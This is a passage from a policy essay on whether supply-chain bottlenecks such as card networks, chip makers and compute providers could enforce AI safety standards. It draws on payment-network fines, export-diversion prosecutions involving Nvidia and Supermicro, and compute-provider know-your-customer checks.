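Nvidia and TSMC are harder to replace than any smelter, so a demand from either would carry more weight. But a smelter's auditor traces ore back to the mine, while a chip maker enforcing safety standards would have to trace its chips forward to their users. Chips are easier to trace than ore in one respect, because each can keep its own serial number and they aren't melted together. But once a distributor has resold a server, the chip maker may depend on the distributor's records, just as the smelter depends on tags. Chip sellers' audits of server buyers have also failed.

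A large compute provider often deals with the developer directly, but it could still make the same mistake as the three smelters. A developer that divided its work among three providers might look like a medium-sized customer to each, even if its combined use was large enough to bring it under a stricter safety standard. To notice this, the providers or a trusted outsider would have to combine the providers' records, which the providers, like smelters, are likely to regard as confidential.

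Even the combined records would show nothing about safety tests. The developer produces the test results and has an interest in favorable ones. A cloud company that only checks whether its customer has submitted a safety report is relying on that report just as a smelter relies on a tag. The check is much more useful if an independent inspector has watched or repeated the tests, just as a tag is more reliable if someone honest was at the mine when the bag was filled.

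## Card networks: fines, blacklists and cut-offs

A failed audit hurts a smelter only if its customers care about the result. Visa and Mastercard have more power over the businesses that take their cards, because they can fine a bank for serving a bad merchant and, in the worst cases, expel the bank from the network. They do this under private contracts, without waiting for a court. Their rules deal mainly with fraud, stolen card data and illegal sales. The rules on card data are a fairly close model for an AI safety standard, because they are technical requirements that companies impose on one another.

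### How a fine reaches a merchant

An acquirer is a bank or payment company that connects merchants to a card network and is accountable to the network for them. When someone buys shoes online, the shop sends the card details to its acquirer, which asks the customer's bank for approval through the network and later pays the shop. *SoK* (2026), an overview of payment systems, gives Worldpay, Stripe and Adyen as examples.

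The network contracts with the acquirer, which has its own contract with the shop. Mastercard can therefore make a rule for shops by requiring acquirers to impose it. A contract term that obliges a partner to impose the same requirement on its own partners is called a flow-down clause.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets a fine of $200,000 for an acquirer whose merchant makes illegal or "brand-damaging" sales. If the acquirer can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard contacted it, the fine is $2,500 a day instead. The acquirer usually has five business days to explain itself, and Mastercard may reduce the fine if the sales stop within about two business days.

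The rule covers anything that Mastercard believes may damage its reputation, even if no other rule mentions it. In effect, Mastercard has written reputational contagion into its contracts, because it can fine an acquirer for what the acquirer's merchants do.

Suppose an acquirer earns $20,000 a year from a merchant and faces a $200,000 fine if Mastercard catches it. It should drop the merchant once the annual chance of a fine passes 10 percent. If it earns $2 million a year from the merchant, the fine alone would never justify dropping the merchant, although the acquirer might still fear losing its place in the network.

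Visa also fines acquirers for too many fraud reports and disputes, in which a customer challenges a payment. It replaced its older monitoring schemes with a single one in April 2025, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the payment company Checkout.com. The scheme compares the total number of fraud reports and disputes with the number of payments. The table shows the limits since April 2026, taken from Checkout.com's *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, and the charges, taken from its *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*.

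| Who is over the limit | Fraud reports and disputes per 100 payments | Charge for each report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5 to 0.7 | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7 or more | $8, for merchants at 0.5 or more |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5 or more | $8 |

The limit for merchants was 2.2 until April 2026, when Visa lowered it everywhere except the Middle East and North Africa. The lower limit applies only to merchants with more than 1,500 fraud reports and disputes. According to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the cost on to the merchants responsible.

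These rules can make one merchant pay for fraud and disputes at other merchants that use the same acquirer. Suppose a shop has 200,000 payments in a month and 2,000 fraud reports and disputes, or 1 per 100. That is below the merchant limit, so the shop costs a well-run acquirer nothing. But if the acquirer's other merchants push its overall rate above 0.7 per 100, the same shop brings a charge of $16,000. Honest merchants with a moderate number of disputes therefore have a reason to avoid acquirers that accept anyone.

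Mastercard has also made acquirers look harder for dishonest merchants. Under rules that took full effect on July 24, 2026, acquirers must scan a new merchant's website before handling any of its payments, and must investigate within 72 hours any warning signs, such as a sudden fall in approved payments, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*.

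### The list of dropped merchants

A merchant that loses its acquirer could apply to another. To make that harder, Mastercard runs a shared list, MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants), which every acquirer must search before signing a merchant. An acquirer that drops a merchant for a reason Mastercard specifies must add it to the list within five days, and the entry stays for five years.

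The reasons for listing a merchant include illegal sales, identity theft, insolvency and failure to meet the card-data standard. A merchant also qualifies for listing if customers' banks reverse more than 1.5 percent of its Mastercard payments over three months and the reversals total at least $5,000. Opening a new company under another name may not help a listed merchant, because an acquirer's search also compares owners' names, addresses, phone numbers and tax numbers. The search also matches names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ". If another acquirer lists the merchant within a year of the search, the acquirer that searched gets an alert.

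Kandori's labels worked in much the same way, letting traders recognize a cheat they had never met. Mastercard says explicitly that an acquirer may still sign a merchant listed on MATCH, but an acquirer that does so knows it will have trouble explaining itself if the merchant misbehaves again.

MATCH also has a weakness, which is that the acquirer that drops a merchant decides whether the merchant belongs on the list. The New York diamond club avoided this problem by having arbitrators hear a dispute before other dealers learned about it. Mastercard removes an entry only if the acquirer reports that it made a mistake, or if a merchant listed for breaking the card-data standard later proves that it complies. The acquirer must answer a removal request within 30 days, but nobody independent reviews its answer.

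The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes a well-known merchant that an acquirer listed on MATCH for "fraud" during a public controversy. The merchant had committed no fraud, and MATCH has no category for bad publicity. The acquirer eventually withdrew the entry and admitted that it had dropped the merchant purely to protect its own reputation.

A shared list of AI developers that had broken safety standards would make it harder for them to move from one compute provider to the next. It would also let one provider's error, or its grudge against a competitor, shut a developer out everywhere.

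### A security standard for card data

Anyone who handles card numbers must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card networks created in 2004. It covers matters such as encryption, passwords and security testing. Like an AI safety standard, it sets out precautions for companies to take against harm that may never happen and would fall largely on other people.

The proof of compliance that Mastercard requires from a merchant depends on the merchant's size. A merchant with more than six million Mastercard payments a year needs a full annual assessment by a certified assessor, who may be its own employee. One with between one and six million fills in a questionnaire, sometimes with an assessor's help. Most small merchants must follow the standard but do not have to prove to Mastercard that they do.

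Acquirers collect the results and pay fines for failures. For a large merchant, the fine can reach $25,000 for the first violation in a year and $200,000 for the fourth. If thieves steal card data, Mastercard can charge the acquirer up to $100,000 for each requirement the merchant broke, plus part of the cost of replacing customers' cards. Mastercard may waive some or all of this if an approved assessor confirms that the merchant was complying at the time of the theft. The possible waiver gives merchants a reason to comply before a theft happens, and a similar one might appeal to AI developers.

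Compliance has been poor. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that full compliance among those it examined was 55.4 percent in 2016, 27.9 percent in 2019 and 43.4 percent in 2020. Many of the companies that fell short had passed their previous annual assessment and then let their precautions lapse.

For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), researchers built an online shop with deliberate security flaws and asked six commercial scanning services to check it. None fully followed the official scanning guidelines, and some certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification.

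Fines can therefore get nearly every merchant certified without making them secure. Merchants choose and pay their own assessors, so the assessors have little reason to be strict. The standard may still have improved security, since these figures do not show how careless merchants would have been without it.

### Closing the accounts behind spam

The best evidence that payment cut-offs work comes from research on junk email between 2010 and 2012. On October 27, 2010, a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. It linked to a website with a Russian address, hosted on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the acquirer was a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came by post from Chennai, India.

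In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this order and many others to find out which part of the business was hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from spam over three months, and bought medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software from the advertised sites. Banks gave them payment records for 76 purchases, which only 13 acquirers had handled. The researchers estimated in 2011 that three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam they had collected.

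Banks were the bottleneck in the spam trade because its other suppliers were easy to replace. Spammers could replace a web address for about a dollar and had thousands of hosting companies to choose from. But a new acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, took days or weeks to arrange, and few would knowingly accept such risky customers.

Soon afterwards, companies whose products the spammers were copying began to exploit this weakness. They placed test orders, identified the acquirer from the payment record and complained to the card network. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results at 40 sales operations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. They tried to place 676 orders over about two years, and 30 acquirers processed the 429 that went through. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints.

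A merchant account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from an operation after one of its accounts had stopped being used.

| Next order | After a complaint | Without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No later order succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

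Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but most sellers found another bank. The share that never completed another sale was only slightly higher than among accounts with no complaints. Some sellers may also have refused orders because they recognized the researchers as investigators.

Changing banks was expensive, though. Acquirers typically held back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months in case customers wanted refunds, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. PayPal could similarly withhold its users' money. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), a later study of websites that sold attacks on other sites, explains that once PayPal limited an account, the owner could not withdraw or spend the money in it.

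The campaign against pirated software worked much better than the one against medicines. One large software company complained about every seller and then about each new account the sellers opened, until even banks that specialized in risky customers had no reason to accept them. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, someone posted there that all the software operations had closed. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2012) that such action needed neither a judge nor a police officer.

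Some sellers survived by dropping the products that drew complaints. Two stopped selling the complaining company's software but continued to sell pirated software from other companies, and their banks kept them as customers. Several pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to avoid trademark complaints.

Others disguised their business. Card payments carry a code for the type of shop, and in 2010 nearly 90 percent of the pharmacies' payments had the correct code. After Visa announced stricter rules for pharmacies, sellers began posing as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study about 70 percent of the payments had the wrong code. One software seller ran its sales through the account of a Spanish car rental agency, a practice called transaction laundering.

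Sellers also tried to keep investigators out by phoning new customers or asking for identification. One pharmacy's promoter complained that only about a tenth of his orders were now going through, so the checks lost the sellers real customers too. McCoy reports in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that rogue payment companies later shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

These studies are old, and all the orders in the second one used Visa, but they suggest that a cut-off works best when few suppliers will take the customer and someone keeps pursuing that customer from one supplier to the next. The cut-offs also depended on anyone being able to prove the misconduct with a small purchase. A tester could similarly buy access to an AI model and check whether it helps with requests that its developer has promised to refuse, but this would not show whether the developer ran its safety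 tests.

### Cut-offs that also hit lawful business

Selling pirated software was plainly illegal. The networks have had much more trouble when only some of a merchant's business was illegal, or possibly none of it.

In November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. US officials condemned it, and Senator Joe Lieberman urged companies to stop serving the group. Within about ten days, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. PayPal and Mastercard cited their rules against encouraging or facilitating illegal activity, but no prosecutor had charged WikiLeaks, and in January 2011 the US Treasury declined to put it on the sanctions list.

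WikiLeaks said the blockade cost it 95 percent of its revenue, and it temporarily suspended publishing in October 2011 to raise money. Its supporters lost a lawful way to donate. The Icelandic company that collected its donations sued Valitor, the local payment firm that had cut it off. In April 2013, more than two years after the original cut-off, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to restore the service.

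Pornhub is a better case for the networks. In December 2020, a New York Times column by Nicholas Kristof described videos of child abuse and rape on the site, and the investor Bill Ackman publicly urged the card companies to act. Six days after the column, Mastercard ended payments on the site, saying it had found illegal material there, and Visa suspended them. Pornhub soon removed every video from users whose identity it had not verified, which was most of its collection.

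The cut-off changed the site's conduct within days, after years of complaints had achieved much less. It also took card income from performers who had verified their identity and sold legal videos there. In 2021, Mastercard followed with a general rule requiring acquirers to make sure that adult sites checked the age and identity of the people in each video, reviewed material before publishing it and dealt with complaints within seven business days.

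A woman who had appeared in videos on Pornhub as a child sued Visa and the site's owner, MindGeek. In July 2022, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss her claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek to profit from child pornography. The judge reasoned that Visa had allegedly known about the material and kept giving MindGeek the means to make money from it. The ruling did not decide whether Visa was liable, but within a week Visa and Mastercard had also suspended payments for advertising on MindGeek's sites. A lawsuit like this exposes a supplier to legal risk as well as blame.

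In August 2021, OnlyFans, a subscription site that depended heavily on sex workers, announced that it would ban sexually explicit material from October. Its chief executive, Tim Stokely, blamed the company's banks. He told the Financial Times that BNY Mellon had rejected payments connected to OnlyFans and that other banks had closed accounts, apparently because they feared for their reputations. He said Mastercard's new rules had nothing to do with the decision. After an outcry from performers, OnlyFans dropped the ban within a week and said it had obtained the assurances it needed. By then, some performers had begun moving their subscribers to other sites.

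The most recent dispute began in July 2025, when Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving game stores that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, the largest store for computer games, then banned material that might break the rules of its payment companies, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of adult games. Itch.io, a much smaller store for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search, including free ones, many of which it later restored. Developers who had broken no law lost sales without knowing which rule they had violated.

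### Nobody could say who had made the decision

Mastercard said in August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly, and that the payment companies between them had cited both the risk to Mastercard's brand and Mastercard's rule against illegal or brand-damaging sales.

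Both accounts may be true. An acquirer that keeps processing payments for a lawful but controversial game earns very little from it and risks a $200,000 fine. The rule lets Mastercard decide what damages its brand, so the acquirer cannot be sure where the limit lies, and over-complying is the cheaper choice. Each company can then truthfully say that someone else was responsible. The game's developer, at the far end of the chain, has no contract with most of these companies and usually no way to ask them for a reason.

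Mastercard's rules for adult sites were easier to follow because they named specific checks. Card rules have already affected at least one AI company. The model host Civitai lost its card payments in 2025, but that dispute was also about sexual material, not safety testing.

Merchants also have few rights when the network investigates. Under one of Mastercard's fraud programs, the acquirer has 15 days to contest a preliminary finding, but the merchant has no right of its own to do so, and Mastercard can mark the merchant on MATCH as under investigation before reaching a conclusion. In a privacy notice, Mastercard (2025) refers Californians who want to exercise their rights over a MATCH record back to the bank that maintains it.

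Payment companies seem more patient with large merchants. Visa and Mastercard served Pornhub for years despite campaigners' complaints, and acted only after the Times brought the story wide attention. Steam removed selected games, while itch.io felt it had to hide an entire category. The difference may partly reflect itch.io's smaller staff and looser checks on uploads. Still, critics raised the same objection about leniency toward large companies in 2026, over the payment companies' response to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

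Fixed fines encourage acquirers to be lenient with large merchants. A fourth card-data violation in a year costs the acquirer at most $200,000, or about three cents per payment for a merchant with six million payments and less per payment for a larger one. The same penalty for breaking an AI safety standard would lead a compute provider to drop a start-up, but it would hardly matter to Amazon, given how much Anthropic spends there.

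## Chip makers and distributors checking their buyers

A chip maker loses most of its control over a chip after selling it, unlike a card network, which can cut off a dishonest merchant at any time. Each seller therefore has to do most of its checking before delivery, when it decides whether to believe what the buyer has told it.

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The usual way around them is diversion, in which goods sold to a permitted buyer end up with a prohibited one. Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan brought large diversion cases in 2025 and 2026. These cases show how well chip sellers police one another when the law requires it. They concern who may own chips rather than AI safety, but sellers enforcing a safety standard would have to rely on many of the same people and checks.

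### How a server reaches its buyer

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 500 AI servers. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which often puts eight in each server. The server maker may sell to the cloud company directly or through a local distributor, and a freight company delivers the servers. Nvidia may have no contract with the cloud company, although it often knows the largest buyers well.

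Whoever exports the servers must first find out whether the sale needs a license from the US Commerce Department. That depends partly on how powerful the chips are. Under thresholds that the department set in October 2023, a chip's score is

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs an export license for China. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can perform nearly 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. Selling such a chip to a company headquartered in China generally requires a license too, even if the data center is in another country. The seller must therefore find out who owns the buyer, check the buyer's name against the government's list of restricted companies, and ask what the servers are for.

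Until November 2026, an ordinary sale to a Malaysian or Singaporean company generally needed no license. No official reviewed the order in advance, so the main safeguard was the seller's know-your-customer check. In May 2025, the Commerce Department published a list of warning signs for sellers, such as a data center that cannot show it has enough electricity to run the machines. A seller cannot defend itself by saying it didn't look, because the export rules treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

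### What a seller can lose

For a large order, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale, as it is for a bank that breaks American sanctions. If a seller keeps a fraction m of the order's value as profit, and p is the chance that the government catches and fines it, the maximum fine makes the sale unprofitable when

p × 2 > m

A server maker with a 10 percent profit should refuse the order once the chance of a fine passes 5 percent, while a chip designer with a 70 percent profit would accept any chance up to 35 percent. These margins are illustrative, and a seller gives up much less by refusing when chips are scarce. The government can also ban a company from exporting American technology, which could ruin a server maker. People who knowingly break the rules face up to 20 years in prison.

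Nvidia usually faces less legal risk than the companies it supplies. It can lawfully sell chips to an American server maker, and if somebody later smuggles the finished servers to China, Nvidia has generally broken the law only if it knew about the plan. Yet Nvidia has the most power in the chain, because a server maker that lost its supply of Nvidia chips would struggle to replace them.

A large fine for the company may also do little to deter its staff. For example, a salesperson who earns a 1 percent commission on a $100 million order gains $1 million if the sale goes through, while the employer risks a $200 million fine. The salesperson loses out only if the investigation leads back to them.

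### Sellers' own staff

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group sent the servers to a company in Southeast Asia and then on to customers in China, and deceived the auditors responsible for detecting such diversion.

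Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as Constantin reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators. But the company may still face legal consequences, since it received a grand jury subpoena, according to a business blog post, Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The post also reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027.

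An audit of a buyer works best when the seller wants to know the truth. If the allegations are correct, people on the seller's side helped deceive the auditors, including at least one whose job was to bring in sales.

Taiwanese prosecutors described a similar problem in August 2026, in indictments covering 130 servers. They allege that staff at Nvidia's Taiwan office, Supermicro's local branch and a distributor helped 74 of the servers reach China.

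The number of servers is small, but the case is troubling because it allegedly involved all three kinds of seller. In principle, each company in the chain provides a separate check. If each missed 20 percent of diversions, independently of the others, all three would miss only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1 percent. But if people at all three companies want the same sale to go through, the checks can fail together, and adding another company to the chain may not help much. Sales staff also work with their counterparts at the other companies every day, so they probably know one another better than the compliance teams do.

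### Buyers who lied to their suppliers

In other cases, prosecutors have presented the sellers more as victims. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that Dell and Supermicro had supplied to companies there. Prosecutors accused them of lying to the suppliers about who would end up using the servers, some of which went on to Malaysia. Singapore treated a false answer to a supplier's question as a crime under its own law, rather than directly enforcing American export controls. This makes such questions more useful, because a buyer who lies risks prison as well as losing the supplier.

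The US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into another smuggling network, in December 2025. A Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had used false shipping documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Constantin reports that American prosecutors charged a California man around the start of October 2026 with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

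In these cases, very large orders got past sellers' checks, including orders placed with some of the best-known companies in the business. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often the checks work, because turning away a suspicious buyer rarely leads to a court case.

### Supermicro's shares and its tie with Nvidia

Supermicro's shares fell 33 percent after the March indictment became public, although the company itself faced no charges. That drop gives other server makers a good reason to supervise their sales staff more closely.

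But the accused were Supermicro's own people rather than a trading partner, so this was mostly not reputational contagion. Investors may also have expected fines, lost sales to China or trouble getting chips. With contagion, the reputational damage would have spread to Nvidia, which might then have dropped Supermicro to protect itself.

Nvidia had not dropped Supermicro by late November 2026, when Supermicro was still building servers with Nvidia's chips. That decision can be defended, because no court had convicted Liaw, Supermicro was not a defendant, and cutting it off would have hurt many lawful customers and employees. Nvidia could also have demanded changes in private. Still, Nvidia is probably the company best placed to punish a server maker, and it kept trading with one whose co-founder was awaiting trial over $2.5 billion of its products.

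### Nvidia's list of approved buyers

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Asia and had begun checking customers more thoroughly in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Three people familiar with the matter said the checks excluded more than half of its previous customers there. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*, adds that excluded companies could reapply if they made changes, and that Nvidia had acted after pressure from Washington.

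A list of approved buyers puts the burden of proof on the buyer. A new company cannot buy chips until it has persuaded Nvidia that it is safe, whereas a blacklist would let it buy until somebody had a reason to refuse it. A smuggler therefore gains less by setting up a new company under another name. The list also helps distributors, because they no longer have to decide alone, and a lenient distributor cannot take business from a stricter one by accepting a buyer that Nvidia has refused.

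Nvidia almost certainly excluded some honest companies as well. If 10 of 100 customers were diverting chips and Nvidia excluded 52 of the 100, at least 42 of the excluded companies would have done nothing wrong. Banks similarly dropped whole classes of clients, although the chance to reapply is better than what many of those clients got. A small cloud company may still find it hard to meet the new requirements, or to wait while Nvidia reviews its application.

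The list does not cover chips that Nvidia has already sold. An excluded buyer could look for used servers, rent computing power from an approved company or turn to another chip designer. An approved buyer can still pass chips on, so the list's effectiveness depends heavily on how well Nvidia keeps checking the companies it has approved.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed shows how difficult those later checks can be. The Singapore-based company rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's preferred cloud partners. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating it over possible export violations, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

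In November 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100, turned up at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, reports the discovery and quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as denying "to the best of my knowledge" that Megaspeed had diverted chips. The discovery alone does not establish that the chips came through Megaspeed.

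Jensen Huang told two House committees on December 1 that Nvidia's investigations and site visits had found no evidence to support the allegations against Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). That finding may be correct, but a site visit can confirm only what is in the building that day. If Megaspeed is guilty, Nvidia's visits failed in much the same way as the audits in the Supermicro case.

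Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority's account, Nvidia's chief executive did not know or recall why the company stopped, how many chips Megaspeed had bought, or what due diligence Nvidia had carried out. He testified that the company's general counsel was responsible for such checks.

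The committee's chairman accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness," CBS News reports in *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The accusation is not a legal finding, and the chief executive of a company as large as Nvidia would not normally review each customer. But Megaspeed was an important partner, and a company that expects questions about a good customer to cause trouble has an obvious reason not to raise them with its top managers.

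### The halt in Southeast Asia

On November 26, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply with new American rules.

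Those rules had taken effect a week earlier. Faisal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (2026) explains that they introduced license requirements for advanced chips going to the same four countries and to Brazil. They also deal with Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Nvidia declined to comment on the reported halt.

If the report is accurate, Nvidia's power as a bottleneck firm let it stop deliveries of finished servers it did not own, even though Dell and Supermicro had their own contracts with the buyers. Visa and Mastercard, by contrast, depend on written rules and fines to get similar obedience from acquirers.

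The halt was also blunt because it applied to four whole countries. A law-abiding hospital group in Bangkok would have had to wait along with any smuggler. Buyers on Nvidia's approved list apparently got no exemption, though the reports are unclear on this. Passing the checks in July may have brought them only a few months of normal deliveries.

Governments in the region had earlier taken some steps of their own. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring exporters to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice before exporting or re-exporting high-performance American AI chips. This gave Malaysian officials a way to stop servers that were only passing through, but it relied on exporters to declare them honestly.

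### Blame, legal exposure or political pressure

In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." By December 2026 he was telling senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's conduct had also changed, and the order of events suggests why.

Singapore's charges in February 2025 and Operation Gatekeeper that December brought Nvidia plenty of bad publicity, but the approved-buyer list came only in July 2026, after the Supermicro indictment and pressure from Washington. The halt in Southeast Asia came a week after the new license rules took effect. The government's demands explain the timing of both steps better than public blame, which had been building for more than a year.

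Nvidia's shares reached a record $239.24 in October 2026. They fell in November, when Jensen Huang resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. When the board brought him back on November 23, the shares opened 33 percent higher, at $165.57. That implies a close of about $124 the previous trading day, roughly half the October record.

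The fall was much larger than the losses in the event studies, but it is hard to attribute to diversion because investors were also reacting to the loss of a famous founder, the new export rules and a confrontation with Congress. The recovery is more informative because the criminal investigation into Megaspeed and the inquiries in Congress continued after the board's decision. Shareholders therefore seem to have cared more about keeping their chief executive than about how carefully the company had checked its buyers. President Trump had also said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by the chief executive, which may have eased fears of prosecution.

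Political pressure did not always push Nvidia toward stricter enforcement. Trump had publicly called for Jensen Huang's reinstatement, and said afterward, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to Huamani and Madhani. He also said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of export compliance, as Orton notes in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties wanted much more. Senators publicly questioned the chief executive on December 3, and two House committees called for a new export-control law before the end of the year.

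Nvidia reorganized its compliance work during these weeks. It created a board committee to oversee export controls after the questions about its chief executive (Prickett, *Nvidia clamps down on export rules*, 2026). While he was away, the compliance teams reported directly to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress (Estrada, *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*). Nvidia then announced three senior posts, for compliance, security and global intelligence (Morales, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, 2026).

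The reorganization is less convincing because the new chief compliance officer will report to Jensen Huang, not to a board committee as originally planned (Bonifacic, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, 2026). Direct access to the chief executive can give a compliance officer more authority over sales teams. But Congress was investigating Huang's own dealings with a customer, and a compliance officer who might have to refuse such a customer needs some protection from him.

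Political pressure seems to have influenced Nvidia most, largely because the government could turn it into legal risk through new license rules, prosecutions and perhaps a new law. Blame alone appears to have had much less effect. Few of Nvidia's customers are likely to leave over a reseller's smuggling, because they want chips that are hard to get elsewhere. The Turkish banks also responded to threats and not to criticism.

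### Who may own chips

None of the prosecutions depended on whether the Chinese buyers would have used the chips safely. As reported, Nvidia's approved-buyer list and its halt in Southeast Asia did not condition sales on how customers test, release or monitor their AI systems either. All these checks could clear a reckless developer in a permitted country and reject a careful one headquartered in China.

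The rules on ownership can also change quickly. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in that case, to approved customers in China. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military, with the Commerce Department's approval (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). A seller that only enforces the government's rules had no reason to refuse those sales.

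The security requirements in some export approvals are probably the closest thing to a safety condition on a chip sale. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Such requirements overlap with part of an AI safety standard, because protecting a data center from intruders can also protect the AI models inside it. But their main purpose was to keep the chips and their computing power from prohibited users, and the government imposed them, rather than a supplier that feared being blamed for unsafe buyers.

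Nvidia shows little interest in taking on such a role. Huang told the Senate in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. He mentioned AI safety while arguing for openly available models, which he said help researchers examine and improve it. He also described Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's new technology for detecting smuggled chips. Such technology might help establish where a chip is, but not whether its owner meets a safety standard.

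A chip maker that wanted to enforce a safety standard would have to threaten to refuse future orders. That could be a powerful threat to a leading developer, which needs newer chips every year or two to keep up with its rivals. But many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which buy them from Nvidia. Nvidia would have to persuade the cloud companies to pass the requirement on to developers through a flow-down clause like those card networks impose on acquirers.

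## Compute providers checking their customers

A compute provider, unlike a chip maker, can take computing power away from a customer who is already using it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes this a central argument for controlling AI through the cloud, and notes that providers already measure how much each customer uses.

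### What a provider can see

A provider knows who signed the contract, who pays the bills, and how many chips the customer uses for how long. It can usually also see how hard the chips are working and how much data flows in and out. From these records it can roughly estimate how much computing went into a model:

operations = chips × seconds × operations per second × share of capacity used

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to train a model. Each chip can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the developer manages to use 40 percent of that capacity. The total is

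10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

or a little under a third of 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a model to the government.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. But a provider cannot see what data the model is learning from, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, unless the customer gives the provider access to its code and data.

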